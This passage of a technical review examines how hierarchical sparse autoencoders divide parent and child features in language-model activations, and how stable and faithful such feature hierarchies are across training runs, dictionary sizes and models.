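On a text about a poodle, the parent feature "dog" and its child "poodle" should both be active, but this leaves open how much of the activation vector each should reconstruct. "Dog" could supply what all dogs have in common, while "poodle" adds only what sets poodles apart. Or each feature could describe the whole animal, "dog" coarsely and "poodle" in detail, so that either could replace the other. SAE designers have built both ideas into training, and the two call for different decoder directions.

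### How a language model arranges a concept and its parent

Much of the case for adding a child to its parent comes from a theory about language models themselves. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the last step of a model's computation, where it chooses the next token. At that point the model has a vector $\ell$ for the text so far and a vector $g(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary. Their dot products determine the odds between any two tokens:

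$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \ell \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big).$$

Park and colleagues first rescale the space so that the token vectors vary equally in all directions, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Every right angle in their results is measured in this rescaled space.

Adding a vector for "animal" to $\ell$ should make animal words more likely. It should not change the odds between "dog" and "eagle", because then it would partly be a vector for "mammal" or "bird". By the formula, this means that the animal vector must have the same dot product with every animal word. Park and colleagues choose the vector's length so that this dot product equals its squared length. They then prove that a parent's vector $v_p$ and a child's vector $v_c$ satisfy

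$$v_p \cdot (v_c - v_p) = 0.$$

The mammal vector is therefore the animal vector plus a remainder at right angles to it, and the bird vector is the animal vector plus a different remainder. The mammal and bird vectors are not at right angles to each other, since both contain the animal vector. The vectors for a concept with several possible values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, form the corners of a polytope.

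To test this, Park and colleagues took 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. They used 70% of each concept's words to estimate a vector for that concept in the language model Gemma 2B. The dot products of the other 30% with the vector were mostly close to the predicted value, while those of random words were close to zero. When they shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the dot products of the held-out words fell to about zero too.

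Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" raised the log odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log odds of reptile words over mammal words changed by only −0.06 on average, but with a standard deviation of 1.2. The theory holds well on average, but many individual word pairs still shift noticeably.

Experiments that test for the right angle need more careful controls. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same right angles and polytopes appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. In a reply to critics, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few baselines and pointed to a revised version with new ones.

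High dimensionality can't explain the result, even though any two random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, because the test compares the parent with the *difference* between child and parent. If parent and child were unrelated, perpendicular and equally long, that cosine would be −0.71. Park and colleagues did find values far from zero when they chose parents at random.

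A more serious worry is that a parent's words include all its child's words, which can produce a right angle even when the words have nothing in common. Park gives the example of a meaningless child {dog, sandwich, running} whose parent adds {France, scientist, diamond}. Suppose all six words have perpendicular vectors of length one, and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of parent and child is then 3 × (1/6) × (1/3) = 1/6, which is also the parent's squared length, so the parent's vector is exactly perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and its own.

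Park and colleagues therefore estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's. For shuffled words, the same calculation gives a cosine of about −0.24 if the parent has twice as many words as the child, and the measured values were around −0.2. For real words, the cosine stayed close to zero. The parent's vector evidently fits even the child words left out of its estimate, which is good evidence that the right angle reflects meaning.

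It is weaker evidence about SAEs because the method works only at the final layer, while researchers usually train SAEs on earlier ones. Directions that are perpendicular in the rescaled space also may not be perpendicular in the space where the SAE works. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method handles only single-token concepts, so it can't place "Babe Ruth" under "baseball player". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) traces the hierarchical arrangement to how often words appear near one another. In that account, the hierarchy is real and robust but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions.

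The theorem also leaves SAE designers a choice of features. Park and colleagues note that features for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and could be hard to separate. They suggest features for "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "bird minus animal" instead. Both sets describe the same geometry, but only the suggested features can simply be added together.

### Designs that add the child to its parent

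In a small example, the first coordinate of a vector represents what all dogs share, the second what is particular to poodles, and the third what is particular to beagles. A text about a poodle has the vector (3, 2, 0), and one about a beagle has (3, 0, 2). In an additive design, "dog" has the direction (1, 0, 0) and an activation of 3 on both texts. "Poodle" has the direction (0, 1, 0) and an activation of 2 on the poodle text.

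H-SAE follows this scheme most directly. Muchane and colleagues take from Park's theory the idea that "corgi" is the sum of "dog" and "corgi, given that it is a dog". For an activation vector $x$, the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in A(x)} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, s_j(V_j x) \Big),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of active parents, $z_j$ is a parent's activation and $d_j$ is its direction. The matrix $V_j$ reduces $x$ to a few numbers, four if the parent has 16 children and eight if it has 64. The small autoencoder $s_j$ rebuilds those numbers using a single child, and $U_j$ turns the result back into a full-sized vector. All the children of a parent therefore share a subspace of four or eight dimensions, which corresponds to the space that contains the polytope.

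The training loss is the error of the full reconstruction plus 0.1 times the error of the parents' part alone. The extra term is meant to make parents meaningful in their own right rather than just switches for their children. But because its weight is low, children can take over some of a parent's share of the reconstruction, and nothing in the loss keeps a parent's direction out of its children's subspace. The right angles that Muchane and colleagues encourage are between one parent's encoder vector and another parent's decoder direction.

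They also trained an H-SAE on Gemma's token vectors, where the children's contributions are easy to inspect. Most contributions were weak, but on "Chicago" a parent for US states was active together with a strongly active child for Midwestern states, as an additive child should be. Every active parent in an H-SAE must have an active child, so the H-SAE can represent a state or a dog of no particular kind only by activating a child weakly.

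The matching-pursuit SAE of Costa and colleagues adds features one at a time:

1. Take the feature whose direction has the largest dot product with the input.
2. Subtract that feature's contribution.
3. Repeat with whatever remains.

On the poodle vector (3, 2, 0), it first selects "dog" with coefficient 3, which leaves (0, 2, 0), and then "poodle" with coefficient 2. After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used. Cao and colleagues describe the resulting parents and children as lying in perpendicular subspaces. They report that this SAE recovered the hierarchy in a toy dataset with correlations within and between levels. An ordinary SAE and a nested-dictionary Matryoshka SAE could not fully reconstruct that data.

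But the procedure doesn't guarantee that general features come first. If the poodle part were larger than the dog part, as in (2, 3, 0), it would pick "poodle" before "dog". And if the SAE had learned a feature pointing along (3, 2, 0), that feature's dot product with the input would be 3.6, compared with 3 for "dog", so the procedure would pick it first and leave no remainder. The parent would then not activate on poodles. This may partly explain why Grandien and colleagues rarely found parents and children active together in this SAE.

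Tree SAE combines addition with an explicit rule about activation. If $f_c$ is the activation that the encoder computes for a child and $f_p^*$ is the final activation of its parent, the child's final activation is

$$f_c^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Features at the top of the tree have no such gate. The SAE has $L$ layers of features, and its main loss adds up the errors as each layer joins in:

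$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \Big\| x - \sum_{t=1}^{l} \hat{x}_t \Big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the contribution of layer $t$ alone. With two layers, the parents must rebuild the input as well as they can, and then parents and children must do so together. Both errors have equal weight, so it costs ten times as much here as in H-SAE to leave the parent's share to the child.

Cao and colleagues also state what they want from the directions. In their reconstruction condition, both features must help to rebuild the child's concept. If $d_c^*$ is the true direction of that concept, and all directions have length one, the score of a pair is the smaller of two alignments:

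$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big).$$

Activation coverage tests whether the parent is broad enough, and the reconstruction score is meant to complement it by testing whether the parent is still about the same thing as the child. The densely active feature that covered many unrelated children fails the reconstruction test badly. For each of the ten children that Cao and colleagues checked, thousands of other features matched the child's concept better than this feature did.

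To show that their loss produces high scores, Cao and colleagues analyse one parent, one child and one child concept. They conclude that training ends either with a high score or with a parent that has learned the child's concept outright. With perpendicular decoder directions, the loss is 0.5 if parent and child contribute equally, but 0 if the parent copies the concept and the child does nothing. By this calculation alone, the loss therefore favours the second outcome, which they don't want.

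In practice, parents have several children, which probably prevents this. If two equally common child concepts have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, the best single direction for the parent lies halfway between them, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. With more children, this direction moves closer to what they all share. A Tree SAE parent with only one child lacks this protection.

Cao and colleagues also measured the cosine between parent and child decoder directions. Among pairs with perfect coverage, its average absolute value was 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a plain TopK SAE. Random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions would average about 0.03. Parents and children are nearly perpendicular in both SAEs, but unrelated features are too, so a right angle between two decoder directions is little evidence of a hierarchy.

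### A parent that can replace its children

The forest HSAE never adds a parent to its children. Each of its levels is a complete SAE that reconstructs the input by itself, so "dog" at one level and "poodle" at the next belong to two separate descriptions of the same vector. Luo and colleagues tie the descriptions together with an extra loss for each parent $p$ that has a set of children $C_p$:

$$\mathcal{L}_p(x) = \Big\| f_p(x)\, d_p - \sum_{c \in C_p} f_c(x)\, d_c \Big\|_2^2 .$$

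The parent's output should equal the sum of its children's outputs. This loss has a weight of only 0.01, so the SAE can depart from the rule when reconstruction demands it. During training, Luo and colleagues also replace a random 5% of parents' outputs with the summed outputs of their children, and the coarser level must still reconstruct the input. (Their printed formula gives the children's outputs a 95% chance instead, but the text makes clear that 5% is the rate of replacement.)

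Removing the extra loss from training raised the Hamming distance between parents and children from 21.3 to 29.7. Adding random replacement to the loss lowered the distance by only 0.9. These figures don't show how well a parent and its children can replace each other, because they could be active on exactly the same inputs while their outputs pointed in quite different directions.

A parent cannot exactly replace children that are alternatives to each other. On a text about a poodle, only the poodle child is active, so the parent's output must equal that child's, and on a text about a beagle it must equal the beagle child's. A feature has only one direction, so the parent can match both children only if they point the same way, and then their directions no longer distinguish the breeds.

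### Dog and poodle under both rules

In the example, a fine level that describes each text completely has a poodle feature pointing along (3, 2, 0) and a beagle feature pointing along (3, 0, 2). If the breeds are equally common, the best single direction for their parent is (3, 1, 1), the average of the two breeds' directions. On a poodle text, the parent then outputs (3, 1, 1) and the child outputs (3, 2, 0). The squared difference between these outputs is 2, the smallest possible average for these two children.

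The table applies each rule to each set of directions, on the poodle text:

| Directions chosen for | "Dog" outputs | "Poodle" outputs | Squared error if the outputs are added | Squared difference between the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent plus child | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 13 |
| Parent equals sum of children | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | 11 | 2 |

Directions that suit one rule reconstruct poorly under the other. An additive SAE with the directions in the bottom row could still lower its error by setting "dog" to zero and reconstructing the input with "poodle" alone, but that is hard absorption.

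The conflict doesn't depend on these numbers. Let $P$ be the parent's output, $C$ the sum of its children's outputs, and $x$ the part of the input that they should explain. The additive rule requires $P + C = x$, and the replacement rule requires $P = C$. Together they give

$$P = C = \tfrac{1}{2}x .$$

The parent would have to point exactly along $x$ on every input. It has only one direction, so it can't do this for two inputs that point in different directions, such as a poodle and a beagle. It could do so only if all its inputs lay along one line, and then its children would add nothing new.

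In a test that compares decoder directions, the same result can therefore count in favor of one design and against another. "Dog" and "poodle" have a cosine of 0 in the top row and 0.92 in the bottom row. Choosing parents by similarity, as Luo and colleagues do, makes sense for features that can replace each other. If the directions were perpendicular, as in the top row, similarity would give no reason to link "poodle" to "dog".

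The designs also give different results when someone edits the features. In the additive design, removing "poodle" leaves (3, 0, 0), a dog of no particular breed. In the forest HSAE, removing "poodle" from the fine level also removes the dog. To get a general dog, someone has to substitute the parent's output, which is a mixture of poodle and beagle.

### Testing the reconstruction condition

The reconstruction condition looks like a way to check whether parent and child divide the work properly. In the example, the poodle concept's true direction is (3, 2, 0) rescaled to length one, so the scores are easy to calculate:

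| Directions of "dog" and "poodle" | Alignment of "dog" | Alignment of "poodle" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent plus child | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Child's direction includes the parent's, as in absorption | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Parent equals sum of children | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Two copies of "poodle" | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The clean additive pair scores lowest, and two copies of the same feature score highest. Perpendicular directions can't score above 0.71, because a concept can't align closely with both. The condition is good at rejecting a parent unrelated to the child, such as the time feature above political words, but it doesn't test whether the child adds anything to the parent. Activation coverage would catch hard absorption, but not the other faulty rows.

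The score can also change when the reconstruction doesn't. Peng and colleagues pointed out that part of a child's contribution can move into its parent if the child's direction changes to compensate. On the poodle text, "dog" could have an activation of 5 instead of 3, with "poodle" contributing (−2, 2, 0). The sum is still (3, 2, 0), and the same features are active, but the score falls from 0.55 to −0.20. A loss like Tree SAE's would discourage this because "dog" alone now overshoots, but an ordinary SAE has no such pressure.

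In real models nobody knows the true direction $d_c^*$, so Cao and colleagues estimate it by training a linear probe for each child to distinguish tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. They use the probe's weights as the direction. The "true concept" is therefore whatever the child feature responds to, whether or not the model uses that concept.

They decided against using the child's own encoder vector because it tends to contain little of the parent's direction. A probe does much the same job as an encoder, so it could have the same problem. A probe for poodles needs only the poodle coordinate to tell them from beagles, but it can also use the dog coordinate to tell them from text unrelated to dogs. How much of the parent's direction the probe contains therefore depends on how many of the non-poodle tokens in its training text are about dogs. If the parent is common, many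 of them will be, and a correct pair may score low.

The score also needs a threshold. Cao and colleagues accept a pair if the parent and child are both among the five features, out of about 24,000, whose decoder directions best match the probe. In one of their examples, the parent of a "Monday" feature is a time feature, which ranked third. A feature that responds to "Mon" and "Poly" as prefixes ranked second. A cut-off of two would have accepted the prefix feature and rejected the parent. A cut-off of five accepts both, and only activation coverage shows which is the parent.

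A fixed rank cutoff is especially likely to exclude distant ancestors. Suppose "poodle" is the sum of three perpendicular, equally long parts for animal, dog and breed. An "animal" feature then has an alignment of 0.58 with "poodle". If other breed features are built the same way, each with its own perpendicular breed part, they have an alignment of 0.67 with "poodle", so five of them would push "animal" out of the top five. The link from "animal" to "poodle" would then fail only because the dictionary is detailed enough to include those breeds.

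A deeper assumption is that the child's concept has one true direction. If two texts about poodles have the vectors (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), the vectors point in different directions, and the probe can only return a compromise between them. An additive SAE represents both texts by changing the child's activation from 2 to 1. A single direction for the child's concept can't capture this flexibility, which is one of the main reasons to have separate parent and child features.

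## Consistency across dictionary sizes and training runs

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. A different seed or a larger dictionary produces a different SAE. If a hierarchy describes the model rather than one training run, much of it should come back. "Much of it" could refer to any of these:

- **Single features.** "Poodle" should have a counterpart in the other SAE. Researchers usually compare decoder directions and count two features as a match if their cosine similarity is high enough, often at least 0.7.
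- **The space that a family spans.** The children of "dog" may have different directions in each run but together cover the same space. To measure this, a researcher finds the main directions along which one run's children vary and calculates how much of the other run's children they capture.
- **The order of general over specific.** If "animal" is above "poodle" in one run, it should not be below it in another, even if only one run has "dog" in between. The measure is how often this order holds among pairs of matched features.
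- **The links themselves.** If "dog" is the parent of "poodle" in one run, the matching features should have the same link in the other. The measure is the share of links that return.

Two training runs can produce families of features that span the same space even though no feature in one family closely matches a feature in the other. Suppose one run has three children with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another run has (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the highest cosine between a child in one run and a child in the other is 0.67, so no child has a match at a threshold of 0.7. Each child in the second run mixes two children from the first and subtracts some of the remaining one, so a person would probably label the two families differently.

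### Stitching SAEs of different sizes

Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching to compare SAEs of different sizes. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and checked the results on two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They copied a feature from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, they called the feature novel, because the smaller SAE had been missing that information. If the error rose, they called it a reconstruction feature, because it duplicated information the smaller SAE already represented.

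Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted features by their highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE. For GPT-2, adding features with a similarity below 0.7 to the smaller SAE usually lowered its error. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the smallest, and adding all of them to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

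One novel feature responded to the phrase "make sure". Its closest features in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs that activated it, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher.

Reconstruction features have to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues connected every pair of features above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. They turned the 768-feature SAE into the 1,536-feature one by adding the novel features and then swapping the groups, and repeated the process up to 12,288 features. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active features, so the larger SAEs represented much of the same information more sparsely.

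Leask and colleagues also compared SAEs of the same size and found that 94% of features had a match. When they compared SAEs of the two smallest sizes, only 57% of the larger SAE's features had a match in the smaller one. Chance differences between training runs therefore cannot explain most of the novel features.

These results make it hard to derive a tree from feature splitting, because a tree requires each feature in the larger SAE to come from one feature in the smaller one. At this threshold, 43% of the features in the second-smallest SAE are novel, with no match in the smallest SAE. A novel feature could still have a parent that points in a different direction, as happens in an additive design. By comparison, the forest HSAE, which also doubles its dictionary at each level, leaves only 20% of child features without a parent by default. Other features in the larger SAEs closely resembled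 several features in the smaller one, so a tree would have to drop all but one of those connections.

### Breaking Einstein into parts

To study such features, Leask and colleagues trained what they call a meta-SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

The parts of the "Einstein" feature included "scientist", "Germany", "famous person", space and astronomy, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The parts of a feature for the Android operating system were mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. In a test on 1,000 features, GPT-4o-mini had to choose the original feature from five options based on descriptions of its parts. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

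The parts also resembled the features of small SAEs trained directly on GPT-2. When Leask and colleagues replaced each part's direction with the closest one from a small SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Features in a large SAE therefore seem to be at least partly sums of features in a small SAE.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions, and the rest may include what is particular to Einstein. A hierarchy would predict this combination of several general features and a specific remainder. The result is therefore compatible with a graph in which "Einstein" has several parents, but not with a tree.

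A feature's parent in a tree could also change from one training run to the next. Suppose "Einstein" has a similarity of 0.52 with "scientist" and 0.51 with "famous person". A rule that keeps only the most similar parent puts it under "scientist". If retraining lowers the similarity with "scientist" to 0.50, "Einstein" moves under "famous person", although the similarities have hardly changed.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they advise researchers to try several sizes for each task. When they used single SAE features to detect known properties of texts, the best dictionary size depended on the dataset.

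### Splitting as a defect or as evidence

Researchers draw opposite conclusions from feature splitting. Bussmann and colleagues consider it mostly a defect and designed their Matryoshka SAE to prevent it. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) also uses a Matryoshka SAE, on the vectors that represent items in a recommendation system, because general concepts in an ordinary SAE can fragment or be replaced by specialised ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), includes splitting, absorption and instability across seeds among the challenges and failure modes of SAEs.

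Luo and colleagues instead treat splitting as evidence of a hierarchy in the model and use it to build a feature hierarchy. In the forest HSAE, the general feature stays at a coarser level and the specific ones appear at a finer level, so splitting doesn't need to be prevented. Both approaches keep the general concept available, but they differ on whether the specific features reflect how the model works.

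The hierarchy that Luo and colleagues built from separately trained SAEs did worse than the forest HSAE on every measure of joint activation, and Qwen3-Max accepted its links less often. This shows that joint training produces better-matched parents and children. The result is weaker evidence about splitting, because the forest HSAE's loss rewards agreement between parents and children. If splitting alone revealed the model's hierarchy clearly, the separately trained SAEs should also have shown it.

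Training several SAEs with different seeds could help decide between the two readings. If the model divides base64 text into letters and digits, the SAEs should keep finding that division. If the boundary moves in every run, we can probably learn little about the model from it. But a consistent boundary wouldn't prove that the model makes the division, because sparsity can favour the same features in every run. In the example with three colours and three shapes, it always favours nine combined features, even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

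Comparing SAEs of different sizes also requires a baseline comparison between SAEs of the same size. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) compared SAEs with 2,048 to 8,192 features, trained on a model that generates molecules. In early layers, the average best-match cosine similarity was above 0.92. In deeper layers, the SAEs recovered fewer of each other's features, which Varadi and colleagues compare to broad concepts being refined into subtypes. This drop is evidence of splitting only if SAEs of the same size agree better, as they did for GPT-2.

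### Training again with a different seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed. In SAEs with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found similar differences between seeds in three language models, on two datasets and with several types of SAE. They therefore see an SAE's features as a useful way to break down activations rather than a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

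The gap between this 30% and the 94% that Leask and colleagues found has several possible causes. The two studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose matched features one to one, while Leask and colleagues let several features match the same one. The type of SAE also matters, since Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with a sparsity penalty, like those Leask and colleagues trained for GPT-2, were more stable than TopK SAEs.

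In a larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. For every feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs.

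They then compared several types of SAE on the same layer:

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variation explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
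| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK has no parent-child links. It trains one SAE to reconstruct inputs at several levels of sparsity, much like the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE, so it may also be more stable than a plain TopK SAE. At each level, the forest HSAE uses JumpReLU, which gives every feature its own activation threshold.

Dictionary size had a less consistent effect. In one GPT-2 layer, the share of unstable features fell from 22% to 9% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 features. In a layer of another small model, Pythia-160M, it rose from 6% to 47%. Longer training reduced instability at first, but about 8% of features in the main setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

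In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested TopK SAEs with higher values of $k$. For each value, they trained three SAEs with 8,192 features each on an even smaller model, Pythia-70M, and called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs. The share of stable features was 64.2% at $k = 64$, 55.7% at $k = 128$ and 3.4% at $k = 256$.

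The last figure is low partly because 69% of features at $k = 256$ never activated, but only about 16% of those that did activate were stable. The 0.7 threshold was not the main cause either. Lim and colleagues also tried a lower threshold, based on the similarities between random features, and it raised the matching rate at $k = 256$ only to between 12.6% and 15%.

This is a problem for hierarchies because absorption is more common in sparser SAEs. Raising $k$ makes it easier for parent and child features to be active together, but in TopK SAEs it also makes features less reproducible. JumpReLU SAEs may avoid this tradeoff, since their share of stable features hardly changed between an L0 of 29 and an L0 of 93.

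All these figures may overstate consistency. Gerasimov and colleagues gave every SAE the same training data in the same order, as did Lim and colleagues, so only the starting weights varied. Lim and colleagues warn that the shared order probably makes features easier to match.

### Unstable features in a shared space

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable features lie in a smaller space than those of stable features, and that this space is similar from run to run, so unstable features are not simply noise. The main directions of variation among one run's unstable features captured another run's unstable features almost as well as those of the original run. SAEs from different runs may therefore find the same region of activation space but divide it differently.

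The region is large, though. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable features. Even a random 450-dimensional space would capture about 59% of the variation in any set of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled all the unstable features, whatever their concepts, so the result does not show that the children of a particular parent span the same space each time.

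Their artificial data comes closer to the case of a single family. They generated inputs from 100 concepts in 32 dimensions, with 20 confined to a single plane. TopK SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features for the 20 concepts in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs recovered the plane itself far better than chance.

This could be a problem for H-SAE, where each parent's 16 children share a four-dimensional space. Retraining might recover the same space but different children. But H-SAE allows only one child per parent to be active at a time, which may make the children easier to identify than the concepts in the artificial data, where several can be present at once. An experiment would be needed to tell whether H-SAE has this problem.

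It is also unclear whether children are generally less stable than parents. On GPT-2, unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, while stable features more often responded to phrases and broader meanings. Children are usually active less often than their parents, so the lower levels of a hierarchy might be less reproducible.

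Lim and colleagues found, however, that frequency is a poor guide to stability. Ranking features by how often they are active places a random stable feature above a random unstable one 61% of the time, where chance would be 50%. Ranking them by their average similarity to their ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE raises this to 82%. Features with close neighbours were more likely to return, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected. Siblings are close neighbours if their directions all include their parent's, so they could be more stable than their low frequency suggests.

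Instability may also matter less than one would expect from the counts. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features from the reconstruction did little harm, even when they removed four times as many as they did stable ones. They also built new SAEs from the features that reappeared most often across runs, and after brief training these SAEs explained almost as much variation as a standard SAE. A hierarchy of such features would start from a more reproducible set, but it could lack rare concepts that an auditor cares about.

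### Do the same links return?

Two training runs can learn the same features but link them differently. Grandien and colleagues report that the sizes of their hierarchy graphs were stable across three seeds, but graphs of the same size can have different links. Two graphs with 3,000 links among 2,100 features, like the one from the plain TopK SAE for CLIP, would share only about two links on average if their features were identical but their links were random. H-SAE has a fixed number of links, so the number would be the same in every run even if every child changed parents.

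None of these studies tests whether individual links return. Such a test could work as follows:

1. Train several SAEs with different seeds and data orders, and build a hierarchy graph for each by the same method.
2. Match the features of two SAEs one to one, leaving out those without a good match.
3. Take every link in the first graph whose parent and child both have a match, and check whether the matching parent is above the matching child in the second graph.
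4. Repeat the count with deliberately wrong matches to see how many links return by chance.

If $E_A$ is the set of links in the first graph and $m(p)$ is the match of feature $p$ in the second, the share of recovered links is

$$R = \frac{\text{links } (p, c) \in E_A \text{ with } m(p) \text{ above } m(c)}{\text{links } (p, c) \in E_A \text{ where } p \text{ and } c \text{ both have a match}} .$$

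One feature can be above another even if other features lie between them. In a graph without redundant links, these intermediate features replace the direct link. This matters especially when the second SAE is larger. A stricter test could count only direct links.

Suppose the first graph has 1,000 links, and for 410 of them both features have a match in the second graph. If the second graph has the right order for 287 of these, $R$ is 70%. If wrong matches produce the right order for only 41, chance accounts for 10%, so the hierarchy is far more consistent than chance. But the test confirms only 29% of the original links. A researcher should report both $R$ and the percentage of original links confirmed, since an SAE with very few matched features could have a high $R$ based on only a few links.

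The number 410 is realistic for the SAEs that Lim and colleagues trained at $k = 64$, where 64.2% of features were stable. If parents and children were stable independently of each other, both ends of a link would be stable about 41% of the time. The same calculation gives 31% at $k = 128$ and about 0.1% at $k = 256$.

Matching features is harder in a hierarchy than in a flat dictionary, because part of a child's contribution can move into its parent. In the earlier example with $\lambda = 2$, the child's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with its old one, so matching by decoder direction alone would treat the same child as two different features.

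Comparing activations as well would catch this. At $k = 64$ and 128, Lim and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.90 between the activations of their matched features, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. But two features that respond to the same inputs can still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends reporting both how many matched pairs have similar decoder directions and how many pass a test on the model's output.

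The wrong matches in step 4 make a fairer baseline if each one is active about as often as the feature it replaces, so that very common features stay common. A feature that is active on most inputs can become a false parent in every run, so many of its links will reappear. If the replacements were chosen completely at random, those links would look like a real finding.

A model with random weights is another useful control. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features, although automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. Running the link test on such a model would show how much of a hierarchy reappears even when the model has learned no concepts.

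A link that appears in every run can still be wrong if the error comes from the data, as with the trees that always stand by a sidewalk. Training with more seeds would not reveal the error.

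## Faithfulness to the model's internal structure

A hierarchy can have sensible labels, consistent activations and links that return in every training run without describing how the model works. The link from "dog" to "poodle", for example, could be faithful to three different things:

- **The data.** Texts about poodles are also about dogs. Anyone can check this by reading the texts, without running the model.
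- **The model's representations.** The activation vectors for poodle texts share a component with those for other texts about dogs.
- **The model's computation.** Later layers use that shared component, for example to predict the word "barks".

A link can hold in the data but not in the representations, because the model may never have learned to tell breeds apart. It can also hold in the representations but not in the computation, if later layers ignore the shared component. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence:

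| The link is faithful to | Evidence it needs | Useful controls |
|---|---|---|
| The data | Counts of how often the concepts occur together in labelled inputs | A second dataset, where the concepts might occur apart |
| The representations | Directions that fit examples left out of the estimate | Shuffled families, and the same network with random weights |
| The computation | Interventions that change the output as the link predicts | Random directions of the same size, and unrelated outputs |

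### The "pool" feature in CLIP

CLIP's "pool" feature groups billiards with swimming pools and fishing ponds, which is a mistake as a classification of things in the world. Grandien and colleagues attribute this grouping to CLIP's training on text, where "pool" refers to both billiards and swimming pools.

If that explanation is right, CLIP's representations link swimming pools and billiard tables even though the two seldom appear together in photographs. The link may well be part of CLIP's computation too. The SAE works on CLIP's final image embedding, and CLIP's only remaining step is to compare that embedding with a text embedding. A component for "pool" would therefore make both kinds of photograph match the word "pool" better. Someone searching a photo collection with CLIP would want to know this, and a hierarchy corrected to suit human taste would hide it.

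The explanation is plausible but needs testing. If it is right, an SAE trained on DINOv2, which was trained without text, should have no such parent. In CLIP, removing the "pool" component should make both kinds of photograph match "pool" less well, but a billiards photograph should still match "snooker" about as well as before.

Human ratings can't settle whether a hierarchy is faithful to the model. People would probably reject a link from "pool" to billiards, although it may describe CLIP correctly, and they would accept a link from "dog" to "poodle" even if the model had no corresponding structure.

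### Siblings that lie close together

Luo and colleagues treat the clustering of sibling features in their two-dimensional plots as a sign that the hierarchy is inherent in the model's activations. They made the plots with UMAP, which tries to keep near neighbours together when it reduces vectors with thousands of dimensions to two, but longer distances in the plots are unreliable.

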